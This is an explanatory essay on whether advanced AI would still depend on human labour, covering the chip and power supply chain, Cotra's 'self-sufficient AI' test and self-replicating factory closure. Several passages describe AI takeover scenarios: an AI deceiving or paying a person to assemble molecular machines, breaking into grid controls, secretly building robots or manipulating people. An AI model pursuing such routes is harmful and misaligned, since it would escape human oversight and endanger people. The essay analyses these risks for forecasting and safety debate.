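# Whether Advanced AI Would Still Need Human Labour, and Why That Need May Be Temporary

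## The argument that AI's need for people is temporary

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centres powered by the electricity grid. People mine the raw materials, make the chips, put up the buildings and repair whatever breaks. Writers on the future of AI disagree about how long AI will depend on this work. Some argue that the dependence will end once AI can replace human workers with robots, automated factories or engineered organisms. Others expect it to last for decades or never end. The answer affects what human work will be worth and how much risk there is from AI that people fail to control, since an AI that cannot run without people would seem to have a reason to keep them alive.

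Suppose a data centre houses AI systems as good at engineering as any human engineer, but no people are left to work there. The electrical transformer that lowers grid voltage to a level the building can use then fails. The AI systems may well diagnose the fault within seconds, but to fix it they need a spare transformer, a truck, a crane and a person or machine to install it, and they have none of these. The computers stop when the backup generators run out of fuel.

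What these systems lack is hands and spare parts, and the case for calling AI's need for people temporary is that an AI could in time get both from somewhere else. Written out as premises, it goes:

1. AI now depends on human labour.
2. It depends on certain tasks getting done, and not on humans being the ones who do them.
3. A sufficiently capable AI could find or build another way to do each task.
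4. Once the substitute is cheaper or more reliable than people, the need for people ends.

If all four hold, AI will eventually stop needing people, but the argument doesn't establish whether that will take five years or two hundred. Much of the disagreement between supporters and sceptics is about how long it will take.

Supporters propose three main substitutes for human labour. General-purpose robots, which can do many physical tasks without being rebuilt for each, would take over manual work. Automated industry would link unstaffed mines, factories and power stations so that together they could build more of the same. Engineered organisms would replace some of that machinery by growing materials or devices from simple ingredients, much as algae already grow using sunlight, water and a few minerals.

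### Tasks and the people who do them

Hardly anyone disputes that AI depends on human labour today. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, described this dependence in a blog post about AI that might turn on humanity. Humans run the power plants and make replacements for the many parts of the grid that can break. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI computation last only about five to seven years, and engineers learn much of the skill of making them on the job, which other organisations have struggled to copy. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would therefore doom itself. The open questions are how many jobs still need humans, and how quickly AI systems would stop if nobody did each one. Figures on repair crews, spare parts and chip factories help answer them.

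The second premise is, in effect, that an electrical transformer works equally well whoever installed it. This looks hard to deny for nearly all of the AI production chain (everything needed to keep AI running and make more of it, from mines to repair). One exception is work where customers are partly paying for a human. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested that future consumers might prefer human athletes, artists or leaders to machines that perform just as well, and compared such buyers with Muslims and Jews who avoid certain foods on religious grounds. Nobody has that kind of preference about who installs a transformer. Law is a more serious exception, because a state can require a licensed person to sign off electrical work. But people could drop that requirement, and an AI outside human control might ignore it.

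A subtler worry is that people are customers as well as workers. A chip factory keeps running partly because customers pay for phones and laptops. Without people, an AI would need some other way to decide what to produce and to get each supplier to produce it. The four premises don't address this, but it looks like a planning problem, and a very capable AI should be good at planning.

### Could AI find another way?

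Most of the dispute is about the third premise, whose meaning depends on how capable the AI is. Human-level AI can do the thinking part of any job about as well as a skilled person. A superintelligence is an AI much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, including science and engineering. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of machines with general intellectual abilities "far outstripping those of humans".

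For human-level AI, the premise is roughly that the AI could build whatever robots and automated plants human engineers could eventually build, and that it would have a very large engineering staff because it could run as many copies of itself as there are chips to run them on. This route relies on technology that people already understand, and anyone can check progress by measuring how well robots handle cables and valves, how much factory work still takes a person, and how fast machines could build more machines. It would be slow, because prototypes, factories and mines take years however many engineers work on them. For superintelligence, the premise is that the AI would invent things people have not thought of and might skip much of the slow industrial build-out. Its dependence on people would then end sooner, but most of the evidence is unavailable for this version because people can't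 test machines that haven't been designed yet.

The superintelligence version is the older of the two. In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1986) foresaw tiny mechanisms, controlled by microscopic computers, that would build things by moving individual atoms and molecules. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, used this nanotechnology to answer the view that a fast mind is no great threat while it can act only through slow human workers. He imagined the whole of human civilisation stuck in a box, able to touch the outside world only with mechanical arms that move at microns per second. People would put all their ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster arms, and he expected an AI to do the same. Bostrom's 2014 book set out Yudkowsky's example of such a route in numbered steps. The AI learns to design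 proteins that do chosen jobs, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise DNA to order, and persuades one person, by payment or deception, to mix the vials that arrive by courier. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker, and the AI uses it to build a better machine, then a still better one. Bostrom concluded that "a single pair of helping human hands" would probably be enough for the secret part of the plan, after which the AI builds its own manipulators.

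Bostrom offered the scenario as an illustration and warned readers not to fixate on its details. The plan still depends on the staff of a DNA laboratory, a courier, an accomplice and the people who keep the power on. This is fully consistent with the first premise, but the period of dependence is very short. Yudkowsky imagined about a week from the moment the AI could solve protein folding, though he admitted that the whole pathway was only something he had thought up. The jump from mixed proteins to general molecular manufacturing is the weak point, because nobody has achieved it. On this point, the economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique of Drexler*, cited the old saying that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance".

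In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the broader assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their control over the physical world. Davis answered that the much larger increase that came before humans had no such effect, and he wondered whether a superintelligence might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, the fast molecular route loses most of its support. The human-level version still holds, because it requires only what good engineers could do with enough time.

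More recent writers put less emphasis on molecular machines. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI risk, describes in *Planned Obsolescence* (2026) AI systems that use robots to maintain power equipment, dig high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. She includes bacteria-sized machines only as a possible late stage. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* that an AI can rely on human infrastructure for as long as it has to, using existing robots to build better robot factories or existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology. They add that humans started with nothing on the savannah and eventually built an industrial civilisation.

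That is good evidence that it is possible, but an AI would be in a different position. Early humans ate what grew around them, and they healed and had children without any industry, so they could survive thousands of years of mistakes. An AI whose last chip factory closed could keep running only for roughly as long as its remaining chips lasted.

AI Impacts raises a related objection in a post. The group grants that an AI might work out how to do every job in the chain, but argues that an AI that had never practised those jobs would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still find the particular skills hard to learn. Practising first would expose the AI, because people can tell whether an AI is running a chip factory much more easily than they can tell whether it is lying about its aims. One reader replied that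 the post overlooks obvious partial fixes because it was not written from the viewpoint of an AI set on solving the problem. The objection is also weak because it applies only to an AI with something to hide, and companies that want to save on labour will run the same trials openly.

Even if each task in the third premise has a substitute, the substitutes may not be able to carry on together without people. A robot that replaces the transformer crew adds new tasks, because something has to make and repair the robot. The premise therefore has to hold for all the tasks at once, including those the substitutes add. Cotra's term "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with physical infrastructure that could maintain themselves and keep multiplying if every human died, describes a system that meets this condition.

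### When people become optional

The fourth premise treats two events as one. The need for people ends when a substitute is in place on a large enough scale, whereas people lose the work when the substitute costs less or fails less often. These events can happen years apart, in either order. Robots might be able to run every power station while technicians remain cheaper, in which case AI would use people without needing them. Or robots might be cheaper than technicians but still too few to keep the grid running without any technicians.

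Cotra allows that developers could have an AI capable of self-sufficiency and still leave humans to build and repair power plants. If the humans then died, the AI might struggle to build robots in time. She expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies can take over the work of slow suppliers. This is a judgement about how firms behave. A reader who thinks that mines and electricity companies will keep changing at their usual pace can accept the first three premises and still put the end of the dependence much later. Estimates of how fast a stock of robots could double are relevant to the length of the delay, as is evidence on tasks that resist automation and hold back everything else.

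The usual precedent is the horse. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, and only later did cars and tractors replace them. Bostrom reports that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, horses had lost particular jobs well before this decline, most prominently to the railways, and had found new ones elsewhere. The combustion engine was different because it was a general substitute for horses. As late as 1915, a tractor company assured readers in a sales booklet that farms would always keep some horses for light work.

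The parallel with horses supports the fourth premise only by showing that staying indispensable despite many narrow machines is weak evidence of remaining indispensable once a general one exists. It is no evidence that anyone can build a general substitute for human labour. Horses also had no say in whether they were replaced, whereas people own the power stations and can refuse to hand them over.

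### Four claims about AI and people

Arguments about AI and human survival often slide between four different claims:

- AI needs people: without their work it stops running.
- AI finds people useful: they add something, though it could manage without them.
- AI has a reason to keep people alive.
- AI cares about people: it wants things to go well for them, whether or not it gains by it.

The four premises concern only whether AI needs people, and the other claims can each be true or false regardless. A technician who costs less than a robot is useful but not necessary, and the economics of trade explains why even a worse producer can be worth trading with. Being useful does not guarantee survival either. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants the information in human brains and takes them apart to scan them. An AI might even destroy people it needs. AI Impacts notes that its own reasoning assumes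 an AI with long-term goals, and that an AI without them could commit something like murder-suicide. Care does not depend on need either, since machines could do any work that most horses do today, and owners keep the horses because they like them.

Yudkowsky and Soares's website also uses the example of horses, but reaches a much darker conclusion. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* argues that people would survive a superintelligence only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them. It says people would not stay useful, because a superintelligence could get more from the matter and energy in their bodies by rearranging them, and that it would be unlikely to care about them if developers race ahead. Both are further premises that are open to dispute. A person could accept that AI will one day replace its own transformers and still expect humanity to do well,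 because the AI cares about people or because people remain in charge of it.

None of the four premises depends on who is in charge. If people control the AI, an electricity company replaces its repair crew with robots to save money, even though no AI sought that outcome. If people don't control the AI, it has its own motive to replace the crew, who could walk out or cut the power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by AI and takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as separate risks. The end of the need for people matters to both, since a ruler whose AI systems require no workers or soldiers has one less reason to bargain with the population. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it even before that need ends, while they still rely on people for key physical tasks. Human crews would then still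 replace transformers, but under the AI's orders.

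## What AI systems depend on people for today

AI systems depend on people for thousands of jobs, such as replacing transformers. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an online map from 2026, breaks the AI production chain into 109 stages, from quartz mines to chatbots, with 213 links between them. At 32 of these stages, one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The map covers materials, machines and places, but has no figures for the people who work at each stage.

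### From quartz to wafers

Chips start as silicon, which furnaces extract from quartz. Chemical plants purify the silicon, and a machine melts it in a crucible and slowly draws out a single large crystal. Wire saws slice the crystal into wafers, the thin discs on which factories make chips. The most famous quartz mines in this supply chain are around Spruce Pine, a small North Carolina town. Most of the quartz that chipmakers use from there goes into the crucibles, because an impure crucible would contaminate the melted silicon. Globaia's map instead describes the quartz as turning into silicon ingots.

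Machines do nearly all the digging, heating, slicing and polishing needed to make wafers. People drive the diggers or watch over them, load the furnaces and repair whatever breaks. They also replace crucibles, which wear out quickly, so even a wafer plant in perfect condition would stop soon after crucible deliveries stopped. Later stages depend in the same way on deliveries of the gases and chemicals they use up.

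### Inside a chip factory

The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers with light. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a wafer into finished chips takes hundreds of steps and up to six months. To make each layer of a chip, one machine lays down a film of material and another coats it with photoresist, which reacts to light. The lithography machine prints the pattern, and the factory bakes the wafer and develops it much like a photograph. Gases then etch away the unwanted material, and ions may bombard the wafer to change its electrical properties. Finally, the factory strips off the remaining photoresist.

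When a chip factory is running normally, nobody has to touch a wafer. Carriers on overhead rails take sealed boxes of wafers from machine to machine, and instruments measure the printed patterns so that software can correct the next exposure. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, discussed the remaining human work with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* He expected most routine factory work to be automated already, and thought staff were there at night because a machine sometimes needs fixing by somebody who knows it well. He said he didn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view, but much of the human work is indeed maintenance and finding the causes of defects.

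Chipmaking still employs a lot of people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, has more than 90,000 employees, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. TSMC reports that its factories could process the equivalent of more than 17 million standard 12-inch wafers in 2025. That is about 190 wafers a year per employee. We can't use this ratio to work out how few people could keep one AI chip line running, because the staff total includes researchers and office workers, and many of the wafers are used to make chips for cars and phones.

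A chip factory also depends on outside services. The blogger dnhkng estimates in *The Silicon Leash* that it needs 2 to 10 million US gallons of ultrapure water a day, uninterrupted power, and deliveries of hundreds of specialised chemicals. Most of the people responsible for those deliveries work outside the factory.

### The machine that prints with exploding tin

The hardest equipment in the chain to replace is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest layers of advanced chips. ASML is the only company that makes it. A formula called the Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature that a lithography machine can print:

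$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $CD$ is the size of the feature, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, and $NA$, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics gather and focus. The factor $k_1$ covers everything else in the process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres that the best older machines use. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives a resolution of 13 nanometres for machines with an aperture of 0.33 and 8 nanometres for the newest ones, with an aperture of 0.55. Both figures fit the formula if $k_1$ is about 0.32.

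The machine makes EUV light by turning tin into plasma, because no lamp can produce this light and no laser can produce it directly. As ASML describes the process, a generator fires droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a much stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The plasma gives off the EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only about 1.4 millimetres apart. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that the tin atoms lose up to 13 electrons each. ASML's figures for the plasma's temperature vary from 40 times that of the sun's surface, or roughly 230,000 kelvin, to about 500,000 kelvin.

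A curved mirror then gathers the light. Almost everything absorbs EUV, including air and glass, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines use lenses. The light bounces off a mask with the pattern for one layer of the chip, and more mirrors shrink the pattern and focus it on the wafer. One current model can expose 220 wafers an hour.

EUV lithography machines run exposures automatically, but people have to maintain them. Tin splashes can dirty the inside of the light source, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives this as one reason the technology took so long to reach mass production. Shaping the tin droplets before the main laser pulse has reduced the splashes, and the chamber comes in modules that technicians can clean. ASML, which makes the machines, plans to use 100,000 droplets a second and three laser pulses for each. Its *Our business strategy* says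 ASML chose the tin method partly because it promised less maintenance downtime than the alternatives. The company still keeps support engineers near its customers' factories, including a team in Chandler, Arizona, whose job is to keep EUV machines running around the clock.

### How long EUV took, and who supplies it

According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history published by ASML, Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s. His audience at a 1986 meeting didn't believe the idea would work. ASML began its own programme in 1997. Jos Benschop, who led the work, once predicted mass production by 2006, but that year ASML shipped prototypes to two research centres. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Much of the delay came from the light source, which for years was too weak for factories to print wafers at a reasonable cost.

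The technical claims in *The Silicon Leash* mostly match ASML's pages, including the wavelength and the 50,000 droplets a second, each hit twice. TRUMPF, which makes the laser, gives the same rate in *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*. ASML also confirms that it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. The post's "5,000+ suppliers" needs a qualification, because ASML's total of 5,100 is for the whole company, which also sells older kinds of lithography machine and measuring equipment. The better figure here is in the post's footnote, which counts about 800 suppliers focused on EUV.

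Chipmakers still need neon, though apparently not for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lasers. Globaia's map traces neon from Ukrainian steelworks into those lasers, but dnhkng notes that modern EUV doesn't use it. TRUMPF's description supports dnhkng, since the laser runs on carbon dioxide. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of many older machines, and those machines print most of the layers even in chips that use EUV for the finest ones.

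An AI that had to make EUV machines without people would be copying a machine that already exists, with working examples to take apart. dnhkng writes that nobody can skip a 17-year timeline with a clever algorithm, which is a fair description of inventing EUV, but production is a better guide to copying it. In 2022 ASML was trying to raise its output of EUV machines from 40 to around 60 a year, and Hofman reports that the main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new lithography systems of all types in 2025, down from 380 the year before.

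Suppliers are also the main obstacle to copying ASML's machines. ASML estimates that it buys about 80% of its materials and parts from other companies. ZEISS makes the mirrors and TRUMPF the lasers, both in Germany, while the droplet generator comes from the United States. Anyone who took over ASML's assembly halls would get only the last stage of a process spread over hundreds of firms, each with tacit knowledge (know-how that workers gain through practice and that isn't written down in any manual). The supply chain also depends on mined materials. China restricted exports of some rare earths in 2025, and ASML had begun preparing for this in early 2024, focusing on the magnets in its machines.

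### From chip to running model

Before an AI company can use a finished processor, a packaging plant must join it to stacks of memory chips and mount them on a base that carries power and signals. The base contains a thin insulating film, whose raw material Globaia traces to Brazilian sugarcane. Machines place the chips because the work is too precise to do by hand, but people set up and repair the machines and investigate when too many packages fail. In server factories too, robots solder parts onto circuit boards, while workers do much of the final assembly, such as fitting cables and cooling plates.

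Once a data centre is running, software does most of the minute-to-minute work, such as monitoring temperatures and moving jobs away from a failing machine. People replace broken parts, fix leaks in the cooling system and test the backup generators. Many of them are not on the data centre's permanent staff, because outside contractors usually service the large equipment.

Power stations vary in how much they need people on site. A solar farm can run for days with nobody there, while a nuclear plant always has operators on shift. In nearly every kind, automatic controls adjust the output, and people bring in fuel and inspect and repair the plant. On the grid, software matches supply to demand from second to second, human operators plan which stations will run and deal with unusual events, and crews go out to repair fallen lines.

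The transport that links all of this still relies on drivers, ship crews and dock workers. Lee argues that a very small human workforce wouldn't be enough, mainly because the work is spread across many places and one worker can't cover them all, however little there is to do at each. If AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the work that its machines can't. His other examples include replacing fibre-optic cable on telephone poles and connecting it in crawl spaces.

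### If all human work stopped at once

Nobody has tested how long AI would keep running if everyone stopped work on the same day. Engineering knowledge supports a rough timeline, though sites would differ widely. Suppose first that the AI systems have no robots and no access to power grid controls.

If all human work stopped, AI systems might run almost normally for a few hours. Automatic controls would keep balancing the grid, but a power station that shut down over a minor fault would stay shut because nobody would be there to deal with it. Other stations and lines would have to carry its load. When the strain grew too large, protective switches would disconnect them to prevent damage, and the failures could spread into a regional blackout. Demand for power would also be unusual, since factories and offices would no longer follow their normal pattern. A large blackout within a day or so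 would not be surprising. Control rooms and field crews have to work together to carefully restart a dead grid one section at a time.

Data centres would then switch to batteries, which last minutes, and to diesel generators, which usually have fuel for between half a day and a few days. No one would deliver more. Cooling could fail sooner, and if the pumps stopped while the chips were still working, the chips would overheat and shut down within minutes. Most of the world's AI would probably be off by the end of the first week.

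A few sites could last for weeks or longer, such as a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam or one with its own solar panels and batteries. Coal stations would use up their stockpiles, and gas-fired stations would depend on wells and pipeline compressors that nobody was tending. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for more than a year, but its safety systems would normally shut it down once the surrounding grid failed. At the surviving sites, small faults would build up. A clogged filter or leaking pump can stop a cooling system long before the chips wear out.

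If AI already ran the power grid's control rooms, a few data centres might keep running for months or years without people. Much control-room work is cognitive, so an AI with access could do it, and it could cut off every other customer to save power for those data centres. A handful of hydroelectric dams might then be enough. Physical damage, such as a tree falling across a power line, would eventually stop the last machines. The AI would also have needed people to give it the controls in advance, unless it had broken into them.

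### How long the hardware lasts

The lifespan of the chips becomes the limit only at sites where power and cooling last. AI Impacts gives a GPU's lifespan as five to seven years, but that figure doesn't show how failures are spread over time. If chips fail at a steady rate and last six years on average, the share still working after $t$ years is $e^{-t/6}$, or 85% after one year, 43% after five and 19% after ten. If they wear out with age instead, nearly all would survive the first few years and then most would fail close together. Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get new chips would keep the old ones, so they might stay in use longer than they do commercially.

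Failures do more harm when chips work in groups. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs. If each GPU independently has a 90% chance of still working, the chance that all eight do is only 43%. Software can partly compensate by running a model on the chips that still work. The AI could also leave most of its chips switched off and turn them on as others failed, which would need no human labour. When a pump wore out, the AI could switch to another only if somebody had already installed one. Fans, pumps and the spinning disks that many data centres use for bulk storage have moving parts, and they may well fail before the GPUs.

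Good maintenance can keep machines working for decades. About 95% of the machines that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. ASML wants to keep one model from the early 1990s working until at least 2035. To do that, its engineers are redesigning electronic parts that nobody makes any more and recovering documentation, while colleagues who knew the machine retire. Without people, an AI would have to do that kind of work for every old machine it relied on.

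### Keeping machines running and making new ones

Cotra separates the work of keeping existing AI systems running, which covers power, buildings and repairs, from the work of making more AI, which also requires mines, wafer plants, chip factories and new power stations. She suggests that an AI population could grow for a while without this extra work by making its code more efficient or training smaller models, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those savings would eventually run out.

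AI systems need electricity workers more urgently than they need chip makers. If every chip factory closed tomorrow, existing systems could run for years as long as the power stayed on, but if every electricity worker stopped, most would be off within days. This weakens part of the argument in *The Silicon Leash*, where dnhkng expects a superintelligence to depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. EUV machines and chip factories limit how fast AI can replace and add to its hardware, but they have much less to do with whether it could survive the first month without human workers.

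Over a long enough period, keeping existing machines running requires much of the industry that makes new ones, because spare parts run out. A data centre can keep a few pumps in a storeroom, but eventually it needs a factory that makes pumps, and that factory needs steel and electric motors. Large transformers are already scarce, and Globaia lists them among items with years-long order backlogs.

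### How many people does AI need?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, though she said she didn't know the real number and gave no breakdown. Lee, with whom she was discussing the question, raised no objection. Cotra wants a detailed map of the whole chain that sustains these systems, showing what people and robots do at each stage and how many people could vanish without affecting the AI systems. Somebody could then track whether the number of people needed was shrinking.

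The best-known companies account for very little of Cotra's figure. TSMC has more than 90,000 employees and ASML more than 44,000, together under 1.5% of even ten million. If she is roughly right, nearly all of the people AI needs work elsewhere, in places like power companies, mines, ports and the many factories that make ordinary parts.

The total also depends heavily on whom one counts. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that it is hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. A company that makes photoresist, for example, may also supply makers of car electronics and medical devices. One could count all its workers, because AI needs the company to exist, or only the share whose output ends up in AI chips. dnhkng argues that such a company might drop the product if its other customers disappeared, which favours counting all its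 workers. A broader definition would also include the farmers who feed the workers and the teachers who train their replacements, and the total could then be far higher than tens of millions.

The minimum number of people AI systems need would be much smaller than the number now involved, because an AI short of workers could shut down whatever it didn't need. Nobody seems to have published either count since Cotra asked for one. Globaia's map of 109 stages comes closest and would be a sensible place to start. Somebody would have to add the number of workers at each stage, the share of their output that goes to AI, and how long AI systems could keep running if those workers left.

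## What it means for AI to be self-sufficient

AI would be self-sufficient if it no longer needed any people. Cotra (2026) proposes a test for this in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January post in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. The test applies to "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure", which means the chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and the robots that run that industry. The systems pass if they could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" even if "every human being suddenly dropped dead".

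To be self-sufficient, AI systems have to keep the power on, and repair and eventually replace their equipment as it wears out. They have to make more copies of themselves, which eventually means building more hardware. They also have to keep growing when good ores run out, when their own factories heat or pollute their surroundings, and when a geomagnetic storm threatens the power grid.

Cotra thinks indefinite growth would require science far beyond what people know today, so "indefinitely" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy, and nobody could check it in advance. Her footnote allows growth to stop at hard physical limits, such as the number of AI systems the Earth can support if space travel proves impossible. Her own forecast is about whether AI systems could probably keep living, growing and evolving for centuries. This is a more practical test, because an AI that could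 run mines and chip factories for that long would have plenty of time to work on later problems.

Cotra wanted a milestone that was less open to dispute than artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the commentator Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. Cotra disagreed, but she thought the term was too vague to be worth arguing over. Self-sufficiency is less vague, since an AI that depends on human power engineers clearly doesn't qualify.

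### Buterin's version

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had already defined AGI similarly in a post on X. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik* and Coinlive, he would call an AI an AGI if, after all humans suddenly disappeared, it could carry on civilisation by itself in a robot body. He accepted that this would be very hard to measure, but thought it captured the difference many people sense between a tool that constantly needs human input and a self-sufficient form of life.

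Buterin assumes the AI has a body, whereas Cotra's test counts only robots that exist or that the AI could build in time. Buterin also doesn't specify how many bodies the AI has. Even a brilliant engineer couldn't keep a power grid running with one body, but a hundred million bodies would be a larger workforce than Japan's.

He reserves "superintelligence" for AI so good that people working alongside it add nothing to productivity, as in chess. By his definitions, then, people could still be useful to an AI that no longer needed them.

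### Why deployment counts

An AI with every skill that self-sufficiency requires would still fail Cotra's test if people were doing the physical work. Cotra calls this "a feature rather than a bug", because it reveals disagreements about how fast companies would automate. She expects a delay of at most a couple of years between AI gaining the skills and taking over the work, while somebody else might expect thirty. If both forecast only when AI will have the skills, they might give the same date and never notice that they disagree.

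The test also helps determine whether AI could survive after killing everyone, because an AI that knew how to build robots would still need actual robots to repair power lines.

The drawback is that a single date now depends on both AI's skills and how quickly people adopt robots. If AI still isn't self-sufficient in 2045, it may lack the skills, or mining companies may be slow to buy robots. A government worried about losing control of AI would want to know which, because a skilled AI might get the missing robots by manipulating people or building them in secret. Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking safety measures. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient, because a few people will still be doing odd jobs across the production chain and it won't be clear how easily AI could replace them.

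### Machines that build themselves

Engineers faced much the same problem when they tried to design machines that could copy themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA study, traces the theory of such machines to the mathematician John von Neumann. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, with its instructions on a memory tape. The machine picks up parts one at a time and throws back any it doesn't need. It joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate, then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

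Von Neumann's tape has to describe only the machine, because the machine can copy the tape without interpreting it. This answers the old objection that a machine that builds itself would need a complete description of itself, including a description of the description, and so on for ever.

A system can reproduce without being self-sufficient if someone else supplies the parts. The NASA team gave the example of a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. That robot copies itself in a sense, but somebody else has done nearly all the work. Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and work that a self-reproducing system supplies.

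Freitas and Zachary (1981), who wrote up the same study's design for a factory on the Moon, say the factory has parts closure only if it can make every one of its smallest components. Closure of materials means it can obtain and process every substance it needs, and closure of energy means it can generate enough power in the right form. Closure of information means it can control all the work itself. A factory that made every part but relied on operators on Earth to steer its robots would lack closure of information. The factory also has to make enough of each part, fast enough.

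Tools count as well. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar factories, includes every tool that the factory needs for making its components. This can make the list of parts much longer. Suppose a design starts with $P_0$ kinds of part, and making each kind requires $m$ further kinds on average, which in turn require others at the same rate. If $m$ is less than 1, the total is

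$$P = P_0(1 + m + m^2 + \dots) = \frac{P_0}{1-m}$$

A design with 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 2,000 if $m$ were 0.5, and with 10,000 if it were 0.9. If $m$ were 1 or more, the list of parts would never end and closure would be impossible. We know the list can end because the world's industry as a whole already makes all its own machines, though it does so with a human workforce.

A system can have full closure and still take inputs from its surroundings. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that on a strict reading humans lack full closure of materials, because they must get vitamin C from outside their bodies. An AI could likewise depend on sunlight and iron ore for ever without needing people. Cotra's test concerns only the inputs that would stop arriving if people died.

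The NASA team planned to raise closure in stages. As Freitas and Merkle describe the plan, robot arms would first assemble copies of themselves and their computer from ready-made circuit boards and limb sections. Later they would start from individual chips, motors and gears, and in the final stage they would also build the machines that make those parts. NASA's next leadership chose not to fund the work.

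### Why 99% closure can still mean dependence

Closure gets much more expensive as it approaches 100%. Freitas and Zachary showed this for materials by calculating how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to build a kilogram of new factory. For a chemical element $n$, the amount is

$$R_n = \frac{O_n}{E_n I_n}$$

Here $O_n$ is the element's share of the finished factory, $I_n$ is its share of the soil, and $E_n$ is the fraction that the chemical plant extracts. If $R_n$ is 10, the factory has to process ten kilograms of soil for each kilogram it builds to get enough of that element. It can extract all its elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest $R_n$ determines how much soil it needs.

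A factory made from the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram built to reach full closure, while a simpler design with 18 elements would need only 45. Yet every mix of elements tested passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms. Nearly all the additional soil was needed to extract small amounts of rare elements.

Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might be cheaper for a Moon base to make only 90–95% of what it needs and ship the rest from Earth. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts". Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had put them at 4–10% of the total, including microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. This plan is sensible when people on Earth can supply the base, but it wouldn't work in Cotra's test, which assumes that the people who make the vitamin parts are dead.

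Suppose AI systems run a robot industry with 99% closure by mass, and the missing 1% is chips. Each new 100-kilogram robot then needs one kilogram of chips from outside. If the chips stop coming, the industry can still make 99 kilograms of every robot, but none of the robots will work. The number it can finish is

$$N = \min_i \frac{S_i}{a_i}$$

where $S_i$ is the supply of input $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount that each robot needs. If the supply of any one input is zero, so is $N$. Closure by mass is therefore a poor measure of independence, because chips are very light for how hard they are to make. An industry could score 99% and still lack the most difficult factory in the whole chain.

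On the other hand, light parts are easy to store. A thousand tonnes of chips would be enough for a million of these robots, so an AI with a large stockpile would have years to build its own chip factory. It could also switch to older kinds of chip that don't require EUV lithography, just as using fewer elements made the lunar factory easier to close. Older chips would make the AI slower or increase its power use, and it isn't clear how capable an AI running on them could be.

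### When AI needs fewer people

In conversation with Lee, Cotra called full self-sufficiency a pretty late milestone and said that weaker milestones would probably matter more for policy. One could forecast how many people a given population of AI systems still needs, and whether those people must be experts. Lee's examples of scattered work suggest also measuring how spread out they must be.

If 30 million people now do the work that AI depends on, which fits Cotra's guess of tens of millions, automating 99% of that work would leave enough for 300,000 people. If they were spread evenly across 20,000 mines, ports, power stations and factories, each site would have 15 workers. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time workers, so each site would have about three people there at any time.

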